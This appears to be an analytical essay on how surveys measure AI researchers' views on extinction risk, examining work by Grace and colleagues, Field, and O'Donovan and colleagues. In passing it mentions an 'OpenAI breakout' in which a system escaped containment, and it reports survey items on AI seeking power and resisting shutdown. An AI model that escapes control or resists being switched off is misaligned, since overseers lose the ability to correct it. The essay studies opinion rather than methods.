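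Harman's solution was that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Once the researcher has seen an alarming experiment, they may no longer know that AI is safe, and so may no longer know that the experiment is misleading. Kripke answered that he meant a resolution made in advance, while the person still has the knowledge. Fantl accepts the unwelcome conclusion, at least in some cases, and compares it to the principle that if a gun is empty, it is safe to shoot. The principle is true but dangerous to anyone who wrongly believes the gun is empty.

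Whether or not the paradox can be solved, the answer of a researcher who has resolved to ignore contrary evidence can reflect only what they knew when they made up their mind. This is a particular problem in AI because some of the relevant facts change. In 2016 a researcher could know that no AI system was able to write a large program. If they had then resolved to ignore all claims to the contrary, they wouldn't have noticed when that stopped being true.

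### Leaving the question to others

Another defence of not engaging is that amateurs who investigate hard questions tend to get them wrong. In *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, Michael Huemer (2005) considers an ordinary person who wants a true belief about a public controversy. They can adopt the view most experts hold, suspend judgement, or assess the arguments themselves. Huemer argues that assessing the arguments is usually the worst choice. If the experts agree and the amateur disagrees with them, the amateur is probably wrong. If the experts disagree despite their advantages, an amateur is unlikely to do better.

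Huemer tests this with the example of a student who has passed a course in critical thinking, thoroughly studies a theory in ethics and concludes that it is correct. Few professors would adopt the theory on the student's word, so Huemer asks why the student should rely on the same reasoning.

Whether this favours the researcher who has left AI risk to others depends on who the experts are. Huemer defines them as intelligent, well-informed people who have spent considerable time studying the issue. By that definition, an AI researcher who has never studied extinction risk is an amateur on the subject. The people who have studied it disagree with one another, and Huemer advises suspending judgement in such cases. A researcher who followed this advice would be undecided, with no more reason to call the risk negligible than to call it severe.

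Huemer allows an exception where the experts have not generally tried to assess the arguments, in which case an amateur's own study may be the best option. If "the experts" means AI researchers in general, the exception may well apply, since few of those whom Grace and colleagues surveyed had thought hard about smarter-than-human machines. Deferring to a field is reasonable when some of its members have checked the claim, but if each researcher assumes that others have checked it, possibly nobody has.

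People also dismiss claims because they think they would have heard if the claims were true. Sanford Goldberg, who has studied this reasoning, writes in the Illinois Times that anyone who hasn't heard that the Eiffel Tower has collapsed can safely assume it's still standing. But the same reasoning misled a friend of his, who denied that extreme poverty had fallen sharply over two decades. It had, but newspapers had paid the change little attention. Goldberg says the reasoning is fairly safe when the facts are easy to observe, competent reporters would publish them, and the person would come across the reports.

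"I would have heard" is a weak reason for an AI researcher to doubt that their field is building something that could end humanity. The facts aren't easy to observe, because the argument concerns systems that nobody has built. And any researcher who follows the news has heard prominent colleagues say that the field is building such a thing.

The researcher could answer that if the warnings were any good, the field would have accepted them by now. In *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, Levy (2026) makes a similar argument about objections to scientific opinion. Levy argues that a layperson may ignore an objection if experts would have addressed it had it deserved an answer, they would have changed their minds had it been strong enough, and the layperson would have heard about the change. Hrishikesh Joshi thinks the public can trust experts only if the experts respond even to bad objections. Levy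 replies that people who can't tell good objections from bad ones can't judge the replies either.

Levy's principle works well for the main findings of climate science, because many specialists are looking for mistakes in them. Applying it to AI risk means assuming that researchers would have noticed if the argument were sound, which is in doubt because most of them haven't studied it. Levy accepts that people can wrongly believe that others would have noticed, and be unable to tell that they are mistaken. A researcher who reasons like this does have an opinion on the risk, since they have concluded that the argument must be bad. But the opinion comes from their colleagues, so it adds little to the evidence those colleagues' opinions already provide.

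### An expert's quick judgement

The best defence of rejecting the argument at a glance is that an expert's snap judgement may draw on knowledge they can't easily put into words. An experienced programmer can often tell that a design will fail before working out why. A researcher who has spent twenty years watching AI systems break in stupid ways might have good reason to distrust a story about a brilliant and devious machine, even if they couldn't say which step is wrong.

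Fantl and Nathan Ballantyne differ on how far to trust such feelings. Fantl thinks a sense of obviousness sometimes amounts to knowledge, even in people without expertise. He also argues that an apparently flawless argument should move amateurs less than experts, because amateurs should expect to miss the flaw. Ballantyne, in *Let Me Think About It More*, questions whether being an amateur makes it easier to keep one's knowledge after dismissing an argument. He objects that an amateur's sense of what is obvious has not developed from a representative sample of the relevant evidence.

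By Ballantyne's standard, AI researchers' intuitions deserve trust on matters they know from experience, such as whether a particular fault is easy to fix. But they have never worked with a system that could plan better than people in every area, so their quick opinion on whether such a system would let people correct it may be little better than a thoughtful outsider's.

A dismissal also counts for less when the reason for it is out of date. Many of Field's respondents thought artificial general intelligence was too far away to worry about, a view that was easy to defend in 2016. By late 2026, AI agents were writing much of the code at the companies that develop them. This doesn't prove that superintelligence is close, but anyone who put it many decades away because machines couldn't program or carry out a long plan needs a new reason. The OpenAI breakout of July 2026 also weakened confidence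 that developers can always contain a system. It is less clear whether the objection that software has no drives of its own is out of date. Agents now pursue goals through many steps, but people still dispute whether this would lead them to resist being switched off.

Someone's reaction when their reason for not worrying no longer holds helps show whether their opinion depended on it. Suppose a researcher said in 2016 that they would start to worry when AI could do a programmer's job, and suppose it now can. If they are more worried now, their earlier calm depended on the facts and was some evidence about those facts. If they are just as calm for a new reason, that reason may be good, but it becomes more likely that they would have been calm whatever happened. Surveyors could find out by asking unworried respondents what would change their minds, then asking again a few years later.

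### When the worried do the dismissing

Sceptics complain that worried people dismiss their arguments without reading them, and some of them have a point. Yampolskiy's comparison of AI risk scepticism with other kinds of scientific scepticism encourages readers to treat the scepticism as a condition to cure. A worried person who has never read the case for AI as a normal technology, and who puts its supporters' views down to money or denial, is behaving like a researcher who puts the worry down to science fiction. The habit is common among researchers. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 55% of them attributed other people's concerns largely or almost entirely to misunderstanding.

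People who are worried about AI can defend dismissing opposing arguments in the same ways that sceptics can. They too are short of time, and a clever argument that AI is safe could mislead them. Someone who is sure of disaster can use Kripke's reasoning to ignore every reassuring experiment, and can keep moving the date of the catastrophe as each prediction fails, much as a sceptic can keep finding new reasons for calm. Anyone sorting opinions should therefore apply the same standard to both groups, and label a worried person's opinion unexamined if that person knows only one side.

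### A rule for counting

A workable rule of thumb is to count people as disagreeing about the risk only if they have denied the conclusion or a premise it depends on. By this rule, the 20 fellows who answered "never" in Etzioni's survey disagree, and the 60 who gave a date have taken no position. Someone who says "software can't have goals" disagrees about the risk, while someone who says "we should be working on bias instead" is expressing a view about priorities.

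| How the person failed to engage | View on the risk | View on priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Never met the arguments | None | None |
| Heard a summary and set it aside | None, or undecided if they still wonder about it | None unless stated |
| Judged the argument wrong at a glance | Disagrees, unexamined | None unless stated |
| Refuses on principle | None, or undecided if they think nobody can know | Record the objection separately |
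| Thinks it a poor use of time, true or not | None unless stated | Disagrees |

The choice of rule can change the result greatly. In the earlier imaginary survey of 1,000 researchers, 100 were worried and 900 were not. Suppose that the 90 of those 900 who had studied the question all think the argument is wrong, and that of the other 810, 300 never met the arguments, 250 set a summary aside, 120 judged it wrong at a glance, 40 refuse on principle and 100 think it a poor use of time. If everyone who isn't worried counts as disagreeing, sceptics outnumber the worried by nine to one. Under the rule of thumb, only the 90 who studied the question and the 120 who judged it wrong at a glance disagree, and the other 690 have no position or are undecided. Sceptics then outnumber the worried by about two to one.

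The rule probably undercounts sceptics. A researcher who gave extinction a 20% chance would be unlikely to call the subject a poor use of time, so most people who call it that presumably think the chance is low. If 80 of the 100 in the example think so, the number who disagree rises to 290, nearly three times the number who are worried. Surveyors can avoid guessing by asking separately how likely extinction is and how high a priority the subject should be.

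Many answers are also too short to classify. Someone who says "That's science fiction" might mean that the argument is wrong, or only that they don't want to discuss it, and coders could easily choose the reading that fits their own opinion. Two coders should work separately, without knowing who gave each answer, and publish how often they disagreed. Even then, someone who studied the argument for months in 2018, rejected it, and now dismisses it in a few words will look like someone who rejected it with little thought, unless the survey asks whether respondents have studied the argument before.

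Silence also becomes harder to count as having no position as the argument about extinction becomes better known, and the same is true of papers that never mention the subject. In 2009, an AI researcher who said nothing about extinction had very likely never considered it. A researcher who has heard the argument from a dozen colleagues by 2026 and still builds more capable systems may well have decided that it is wrong. But people also keep building because they like the work or expect that someone else would build the systems anyway, and a coder classifying their opinions can't tell which reason applies.

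## Surveys that ask how much respondents have thought

Surveyors can ask respondents how much they have thought about a subject, which a coder can't tell from a silence or a short answer. In surveys of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues had respondents rate how much they had thought about the subject, and Field had respondents rate how well they knew particular terms from AI safety research.

### The five-step question

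In October 2023 Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the Journal of Machine Learning Research. The final version of their paper appeared in October 2025. They asked all 2,778 respondents how much thought they had given "in the past to social impacts of smarter-than-human machines". AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods by its lead researcher, Katja Grace, lists the five possible answers and the example given for each.

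| Answer | Example |
|---|---|
| Very little | "I can't remember thinking about this" |
| A little | "It has come up in conversation a few times" |
| A moderate amount | "I read something about it now and again" |
| A lot | "I have thought enough to have my own views" |
| A great deal | "This has been a particular interest of mine" |

Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of such machines, and 7.6% chose that answer on a similar question about when the machines might arrive. On social impacts, roughly 41% chose one of the top two answers and 23% chose one of the bottom two, leaving about 36% in the middle.

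This is a loose measure of engagement. People rate themselves, and "social impacts" covers unemployment and inequality as well as extinction. An expert on automation and jobs could truthfully answer "a great deal" without having encountered the argument that capable systems would seek power. The fourth answer also combines thinking about a subject with having an opinion on it, so a researcher who has read widely and is still undecided may not know which answer to choose. The scale also does not distinguish people who know both sides from people who know only one.

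One advantage of the question is that it covers past thought. Someone who studied the arguments in 2016, rejected them and moved on can still answer "a lot", whereas a question about current interest would count that person as unengaged. Attrition should therefore distort these results less, though people may forget how much they once read.

### Medians of 5% and 9%

Each respondent also gave a probability for human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, in answer to one of three randomly assigned versions of the question. One version was about future AI advances in general, another about people's inability to control advanced AI, and the third about the next 100 years. Across these versions, Grace and colleagues report a median of 5% among people who had thought "a little" or "very little", and 9% among those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal". They give no separate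 figure for the people in between.

People who think the risk is serious can use these numbers to answer the common suspicion that researchers already worried about AI were more likely to take the survey and pushed the results up. AI Impacts argues that someone who has barely thought about a subject is unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey because of it. If the 5% figure came from enthusiasts, it should fall when they are left out, but it stays at 5% even without everyone who had given the subject a moderate amount of thought or more. This is good evidence against this kind of bias, though it can't show whether sceptics stayed away.

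Sceptics can interpret the same fact differently. If people who can't remember thinking about extinction give the same median as the whole sample, the headline number doesn't depend on anyone having studied the arguments. A respondent with no view may well type 5%, a small but nonzero number, whether or not AI is dangerous, so that answer would be almost no evidence either way.

Both sides are right. The answers of people who had thought little about the question could have produced the headline 5% on their own. This counters the charge that enthusiasts produced the figure, but it also means that unexamined opinion could have. The check makes the 5% more credible as a report of what the field believes, but the figure is weaker evidence about the danger than "a median from 2,778 experts" suggests.

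Some critics suspect that respondents who say 5% mean something far smaller, because people handle small probabilities badly. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates gave answers that differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was put. The low answers came from people who had first seen the odds of other unlikely events. AI Impacts replies that someone who means one in a million would naturally enter 0% or 1%. It adds that if practice with small probabilities lowered the estimates, researchers who had thought more about AI risk should give lower ones, but their estimates are a little higher.

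The reply makes it unlikely that most respondents meant one in a million. It doesn't show that their estimates are good, since people who found the risk negligible may have had little reason to keep thinking about it.

### How small the gap is

A small difference between the groups could explain the gap between 5% and 9%, even though the second figure is nearly double the first. People asked for a probability tend to choose round numbers, so many probably answered 5% or 10% and few chose anything in between. When answers cluster this way, a few extra people on one side can move the median a long way.

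Because the median answer among respondents who had thought a lot was 9%, no more than half of them can have answered 10% or higher. Of all respondents, 47%, 51% and 41% did so on the three versions of the question, an average of about 47% when weighted by the number of people who answered each. Those who had thought a lot made up about 41% of the sample, so at least 44% of everyone else must have answered 10% or higher for the overall share to reach 47%. The two groups' shares therefore differ by at most six percentage points.

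That gap is far smaller than the one in the imaginary survey used earlier to compare selection, learning and attrition, where 40% of those who had studied the question were worried, compared with 4.7% of the rest. If thinking about the subject usually made researchers much more worried, or if worried researchers were much more likely to think about it, the gap should be larger. Two large effects could cancel out, for example if study persuaded many people while others who were unworried from the start read about the subject to rebut it. A simpler explanation is that the kind of thinking people meant by "a lot" has little effect on the number they give.

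The result may not hold for respondents who have studied the subject more closely. Having thought enough to have a view is a low threshold, and the 10.3% who called the subject a particular interest make up only about a quarter of the engaged group. Their answers could differ considerably from the others' without changing the group's median much.

Grace and colleagues warn against reading too much into such differences. They write that more thought presumably improves predictions, but people may think a lot about a subject because it already worries them. The warning applies equally to the medians, since nobody asked respondents what they believed before they started thinking about the subject.

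### A table that conflicts with the rest of the paper

The same paper reports a much larger difference on another question, but that comparison is unreliable. Respondents had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". According to the table, 34% of the 621 people who had thought little gave the extremely bad outcome more than 10%, compared with 71% of the 1,113 who had thought more.

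Those percentages come to about 211 and 790 people, or 1,001 in total. But the paper's headline figure for this question is that 38% of all respondents, or about 1,028 of 2,704, gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. That leaves only 27 people among the roughly 970 respondents who had thought "a moderate amount", or less than 3% of them. It is very hard to believe that the middle group was so much less worried than the groups on both sides of it.

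The medians that the paper gives for the same question also conflict with the table.

| Long-run outcome | Median, thought less | Median, thought more |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 10% | 15% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 12% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% |

In the disputed table, 71% of the people who had thought more gave the extremely bad outcome a probability over 10%. Their median would then have to be over 10% too, but it is 5%. Only 41% of them gave the extremely good outcome more than 10% in the same table, although their median for that outcome is 15%.

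An accidental swap of the 41% and the 71% in the column for people who had thought more would explain all of this. If the two were swapped, 71% of that group gave a high probability to an extremely good outcome and 41% to an extremely bad one. Both figures would then fit the medians, provided that "greater than 10%" in the table means "10% or more". The middle group's figure for an extremely bad outcome would be about 37%, between the 34% of those who had thought little and the 41% of those who had thought more.

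This is only a guess. The same figures appear in Grace and colleagues' January 2024 preprint, so the conflict didn't arise when the journal typeset the paper. Recalculating the table from the anonymised answers, which are public, would settle the matter.

Grace and colleagues describe people who had thought more as "substantially more likely" to give high probabilities to extremely negative outcomes, and substantially less likely to do so for extremely optimistic ones. The correction, which exchanges the two figures, would shrink the first difference from 37 percentage points to seven. It would also reverse the second, with 71% of engaged respondents and 68% of unengaged ones giving extremely good outcomes a substantial chance. Until someone resolves the conflict, the medians are the better evidence. They show a small difference on the direct extinction questions and none in the probability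 given to an extremely bad long-run outcome.

### Experience, and the step that needs an argument

Experience in building AI is different from experience in thinking about its dangers. Of all respondents, 58% gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The share was 59% among those with more than 1,000 citations and 56% among those with more than 10,000, so it hardly varied with citations. It was lower, at 48%, among those who had worked in their field for 20 years or more. Long experience may have taught them to distrust predictions about AI, or they may have formed their views when the technology was weaker.

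Respondents also seem to have been surest about matters they could judge from their own work. Grace and colleagues asked about 650 of them how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits by 2043. About 82% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, which many researchers have seen for themselves. Only one trait, "take actions to attain power", had a median answer below an even chance.

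That is the step in the case for catastrophe that depends most on reasoning. Comparing the answers of people who had thought a lot with those of people who hadn't would show whether people who know the reasoning find it persuasive. Grace and colleagues didn't publish that comparison.

They did show part of the sample Russell's version of the argument, which includes this step. Of the 1,322 people who judged it in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 54% rated the problem very important or higher, 32% called it moderately important, 9% chose "not an important problem" and 5% chose "not a real problem".

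Few people therefore rejected the argument outright. But they had just read a famous computer scientist's case for concern, with no reply to it, and calling a problem important commits a person to very little. When asked how valuable it was to work on the problem today compared with other problems in AI, 31% said more valuable, 30% said less and 39% said equally valuable.

These answers date from October 2023. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but as of June 2026 its website still listed the results as "coming soon".

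### Field's survey of familiarity

Field measured engagement by what people knew. The survey went to about 1,090 people who had either worked in machine learning for at least a year after graduate study or published a peer-reviewed paper. Most were authors from the NeurIPS conference. Field also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers on the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which funded the work. Field received 111 replies, a response rate of about 10%, and acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

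Respondents rated their knowledge of eight concepts on a five-step scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Four concepts came from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, and each set ranged from widely known to specialised. The table shows how many respondents had never heard of a concept or had only heard of it.

| Concept | Rough meaning | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
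| AI alignment problem | Getting AI to pursue human values and interests reliably | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight | Checking and controlling AI as it becomes more capable than people | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | Different goals leading to the same subgoals, such as survival | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Having AI pursue what a wiser humanity would want | 77% | 80% |
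| Machine learning algorithms | Methods by which computers learn from data | 0% | 0% |
| Logistic regression | A basic method for predicting categories | 2% | 0% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields | A way of modelling variables that depend on their neighbours | 41% | 44% |

Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, which overstates their ignorance. In the results, 21% knew the concept well or fairly well, and 37% knew at least a little about it.

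The machine-learning half of the table also shows why vocabulary is an imperfect test. "Empirical risk minimisation" means reducing a model's average error on the training data, which nearly everyone who trains a model tries to do, yet 43% of these experts had little or no knowledge of the term. Most respondents barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge by themselves in sufficiently advanced AI. A researcher could also follow the whole argument that AI poses a catastrophic risk without having heard of coherent extrapolated volition, which is a proposal about what goals AI should have.

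The safety researchers knew the safety concepts best but were slightly less familiar with the machine-learning concepts, especially difficult ones such as Markov random fields. If engagement counts in favour of a person's opinion, technical knowledge should too, and few respondents ranked highest in both. A safety researcher may understand why a system would act to avoid being switched off and still misjudge how current systems learn.

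### Unfamiliar and unconcerned

People who knew the safety concepts less well also tended to be less concerned. Field found a correlation of −0.23 between familiarity with instrumental convergence and agreement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. The correlation is weak, since familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

Some comparisons between groups look stronger. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Of those who knew instrumental convergence, 29% thought that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of those who didn't know it.

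Field deliberately recruited safety researchers, and they might account for the whole pattern. Field reports that they made up 9% of the sample, and the averages given for their beliefs are possible with seven people but with no other number below 14. Their average agreement with the statement about turning AIs off was 1.29 on a scale from 1 to 5, so none of the seven could have agreed with it. If all seven also knew scalable oversight well, leaving them out would raise the 15% to a little over 20%. They therefore probably don't explain the whole gap, but the rest of it depends on the answers of about 20 people who knew the concept.

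Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. The correlation fits that idea, but selection or attrition could explain it equally well. Researchers who dismissed the subject early, or read about it a decade ago and moved on, may never have learned its current vocabulary.

In Field's survey, people's factual beliefs also lined up with what they wanted to happen. Those who wanted artificial general intelligence soon gave an average rating of 3.4 to the claim that people can always turn AIs off, and those who never wanted it built gave 1.8. Believing this claim is a reason to be relaxed about building the technology, but people who want the technology also have a motive to believe the claim. Field describes two clusters of opinion, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent, and learning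 a few technical terms may do little to move someone between them.

Even the unfamiliar majority was not generally dismissive. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Their answers are consistent, because a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve attention, but they would be hard to place in a count with only two sides.

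### Field's reading experiment

Field also tested whether reading changes minds. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, most of them drawn from objections that AI researchers had raised in earlier interviews. They then read one of four short texts, which the survey software assigned at random, and rated the statements again. The texts were:

- an excerpt from Russell's *Myths and Moonshine*, which summarises the worry about misaligned goals
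- an excerpt from Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a well-known warning that focuses on other technologies
- a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*
- a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which served as a baseline because it mentions neither artificial general intelligence nor existential risk.

Readers found Russell's text the most convincing. On average, people became slightly more concerned after reading, but the changes were too small to show that any text had an effect, and responses to the four texts were similar. Field sees this as a sign that people have settled worldviews they find hard to revise. Some of the written comments support this interpretation. Several people objected that their text assumed past progress would continue, which is a reason for being unpersuaded rather than a failure to pay attention.

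However, the experiment was too small to support a firm conclusion. Only 87 of the 111 respondents got past the reading, which leaves about 22 for each text. If people's ratings of a statement changed between the two occasions with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, two groups of 22 would have to differ by about 0.7 points for a standard test to usually detect the difference. Academics and safety researchers differed by 1.7 points on average on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated. A text that takes less than five minutes to read would have needed an effect about 40% as large as that difference, and the experiment could easily have missed a smaller one.

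Still, the result counts a little against Field's own explanation of scepticism. If researchers were unconcerned mainly because nobody had explained the arguments to them, a clear explanation by Russell should have moved them somewhat more than an article about something else. This was not a full test of considered opinion, since a few minutes may not be enough to learn an argument properly and none of the texts set out the sceptical case. But it was the only part of the survey in which chance, rather than respondents' own interests, decided who read what, so the correlations between familiarity and concern can't make up for its weak result.

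### Asking the specialists

Surveyors can avoid having to measure engagement by questioning people who work on AI risk, who will already have considered the arguments for concern. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, sent a short survey about existential risk to about 117 people in the field, and 44 replied.

Such surveys help show where specialists disagree. Two safety researchers who put the risk at 5% and 60% both know the arguments, so their disagreement must come from how they judge particular steps. A reader can learn more about which steps are in dispute from those two than from a hundred people who have never heard of instrumental convergence.

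Surveys of AI safety specialists can't show how studying the arguments affects people in general, because those who find the arguments unconvincing rarely go to work on AI safety. Suppose 1,000 researchers study the question carefully and 100 become worried. If 60 of the worried and five of the unworried then go into AI safety, a survey of specialists would find 92% of them worried, although 90% of those who studied the question were not. In Bensinger's survey, 73 of the people he wrote to also did not answer, and their views could have been quite different.

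Specialists don't always give high numbers. Grace and colleagues cite the 2022 results of Karger and colleagues, in which 15 experts on existential risk in general gave a median probability of 4.75% that AI would cause extinction by 2100. With only 15 people, that estimate is very uncertain, and a plausible range for the median is 1.9% to 14%. The median among the AI experts was 3%.

People who have thought hard about AI risk but don't work on it are better evidence of how the arguments affect those who encounter them. The closest thing to such a group is the 1,113 respondents in the survey by Grace and colleagues who said they had thought "a lot" or "a great deal". AI Impacts notes that the academic AI safety community is small compared with the number of respondents, so most of the 1,113 probably work on something else. Some of them will have considered the case for catastrophe and found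 it weak. The group's median probability for extinction or permanent disempowerment was 9%.

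## Who answers, who declines, and what researchers say unprompted

Nearly a quarter of the researchers in the 2023 survey had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines. The survey had two kinds of question that mentioned extinction, and AI Impacts reports that 97% of respondents answered one kind and 95% the other. It counts this as a strength, since few people can have skipped the questions because they found the subject silly. But at least three-quarters of the people who had thought little about such machines also gave a number, even if everyone who skipped was in that group.

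### Opinions created by asking

The political scientist Philip Converse described this problem in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). Interviewers had asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960, including whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. On a typical question of this kind, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

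Suppose that everyone either has a fixed opinion or guesses, and that p is the share with a fixed opinion. Half of the guessers will land on the same side twice by luck, so

p + (1 − p) ÷ 2 = 0.65

which makes p 30%. For the question on power and housing, Converse put the share with real opinions even lower, at under a fifth. His main evidence was that people's answers matched as well after four years as after two. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the longer gap should have produced more mismatches.

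The national totals hardly moved while these individuals were switching sides. Similarly, the median probability given for an extinction-level outcome has been at least 5% in every AI Impacts survey since 2016, but this doesn't show that any particular researcher would give the same number twice. Surveyors could check by asking the same people again a few months later. A different answer wouldn't prove that someone had no opinion. Christopher Achen, another political scientist, argued in 1975 that much of the switching Converse saw came from vague questions, which people with real opinions can read in different ways.

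Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), tested how answers change when interviewers offer "no opinion" as a choice. They asked about the Agricultural Trade Act of 1978, which hardly anyone could have known of. About 30% of people gave an opinion on it when "no opinion" wasn't offered, and about 10% did when it was. When they asked about a familiar subject, whether Russian leaders were trying to get along with America, offering the choice raised the share with no opinion from about 15% to about 38%.

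Schuman and Presser found that the people who judged the unknown law tended to rely on general attitudes, such as how far they trusted the government, rather than picking answers at random. A researcher who has never studied extinction risk may similarly turn a general feeling about technology into a percentage.

Removing people who would choose "no opinion" if offered it often changes the balance of opinion very little. Among those who gave an opinion on the Russian leaders, about 59% were favourable when the option was not offered and 63% when it was. Offering it on the extinction question might therefore leave the median near 5%, which was the median both for people who had thought little about the issue and for the whole sample. The option would still be useful for showing how many researchers had a view to report.

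AI researchers may be slow to admit they have no view unless someone invites them to. O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers whether companies should need permission to train AI on other people's text and images, which is as much a question of law and fairness as of computing. Only 5% answered "don't know", compared with 25% of the British public in an earlier survey.

An academic AI researcher writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that some colleagues, when asked, say AI will soon surpass people at every cognitive task, yet they seem to live as they did before. Some of them may have thought carefully about this and seen nothing they could do, while others may not have held the belief until somebody asked.

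### What researchers name unprompted

O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", a question that doesn't suggest any particular danger. They analysed 4,260 completed surveys, 3,718 of which included a written answer to this question. After trying software and finding it unhelpful, the team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. The table shows some of the most common worries and those closest to an extinction-level outcome.

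| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Superintelligent or sentient AI | 2.0% |
| Unspecified fears about safety | 1.6% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

The 3.4% comes to about 126 people. Only about 52 said that nothing worried them, one because "it's just a software". Nearly everyone else named a different worry, and most of them took no position on extinction.

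Some of the other respondents do deny the risk. One person in the "malicious use" category wrote that they weren't worried about a superintelligent AI going rogue, only about how people use much stupider systems. Several of the complaints about hype may also be denials. The existing categories sort people by what they fear most, so they mix those who deny the risk with those who never mentioned it. To count the sceptics, coders would have to reread all 3,718 answers and mark each one as affirming the risk, denying it or not mentioning it.

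The 3.4% also depends on what the coders counted as existential risk. Grace and colleagues' question covered permanent and severe disempowerment as well as extinction, while O'Donovan and colleagues gave disempowerment its own category. Adding every answer about alignment, superintelligence, unspecified safety fears and disempowerment would bring the total to at most 12%, since some answers may fall into several categories. But that would overstate concern about existential risk, because a person can worry about an AI system that misjudges a hospital's priorities without expecting it to end humanity. A fair figure is probably between 3.4% and 12%.

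Open questions also tend to miss concerns that people have but don't think of when asked. Schuman and Jacqueline Scott showed this in 1987 by asking Americans to name the country's most important problem. Fewer than 3% mentioned any of four subjects: energy shortages, the quality of public schools, legal abortion and pollution. When interviewers read out those four and said that people could still name something else, 60% chose one of them. People think of a danger more readily when the question lists it, so neither percentage is a neutral measure of concern.

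Still, the London result is good evidence about researchers' priorities. Respondents were free to write anything, so if many had thought extinction was the most pressing problem with AI, far more than 126 would probably have written it down. Even among the roughly half of respondents who agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, only 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed.

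Most respondents were also positive about AI as a whole, with 87% saying its benefits outweigh or balance its risks and 9% saying the risks are greater. Someone could hold a positive view and still see a 5% chance of extinction, if they expected large enough gains in medicine or education. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey by Bao and colleagues of 2,352 AI scientists, 41% of whom saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public.

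Karanam overstated the finding in her article's title, which asks whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat and answers, "Our survey suggests not". The survey question was about their greatest worry. In the article itself, she says that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group wrote about controlling or aligning advanced AI.

Academic habits might have kept the figure down. According to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, academics became wary of talking about the future after the "AI winters", when the field lost its reputation by promising too much. More than three-quarters of the London respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and some may have thought extinction too speculative to write down. But if this had a large effect, industry researchers should have named existential risk more often, and Karanam found about the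 same share in both groups.

Interviews about a specific danger give a very different impression. In the newsletter The Attack Surface, a researcher described interviews with 25 people about AI systems that improve themselves. Twenty ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Unlike the London respondents, who had an empty box to fill in, the interviewees had agreed to discuss that subject and were asked about it directly.

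### The argument over response rates

In October 2025, Katja Grace of AI Impacts criticised the London survey while defending her own. She objected mainly to its response rate, which she gave as 4%, compared with 15% for the 2023 AI Impacts survey. These percentages measure different stages of answering. The London team emailed 99,516 people, of whom 7.6% started the survey, 5.3% finished it and 4.3% were included in the analysis. In the AI Impacts survey, 15% answered at least one question and 14% reached the end. The share who finished was therefore about two and a half times as high for AI Impacts, rather than nearly four times.

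AI Impacts also complained that the London team hadn't chosen its population transparently, had excluded about 20% of the completed surveys, and didn't appear to report any effort to reduce or measure non-response bias, the error that arises when people who don't answer differ in opinion from those who do. O'Donovan and colleagues' paper, published in March 2026, addresses some of these complaints. They had gathered a list of 165,226 people who had written AI preprints posted between January 2020 and February 2024, and had picked whom to email at random. They kept only completed surveys from people who had ticked a consent box, which presumably explains the exclusions. They sent two reminders but paid nobody, and they acknowledge "some self-selection bias".

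They defend their response rate by comparing their 7.6% with the 8% that Bao and colleagues obtained, although the 7.6% includes more than 2,000 people who didn't finish. They mention Grace's criticism only in a footnote, where they call it "an interesting response". Their main objection to her survey is that it asks researchers for predictions, as if researchers had privileged knowledge of the future, and so hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. AI Impacts argues that even poor guesses are useful, because they disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. It adds that any policy on AI relies on guesses about the future.

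Response rates matter less to this dispute than they seem to. For any reported share,

error = fraction who didn't answer × (share among those who answered − share among those who didn't)

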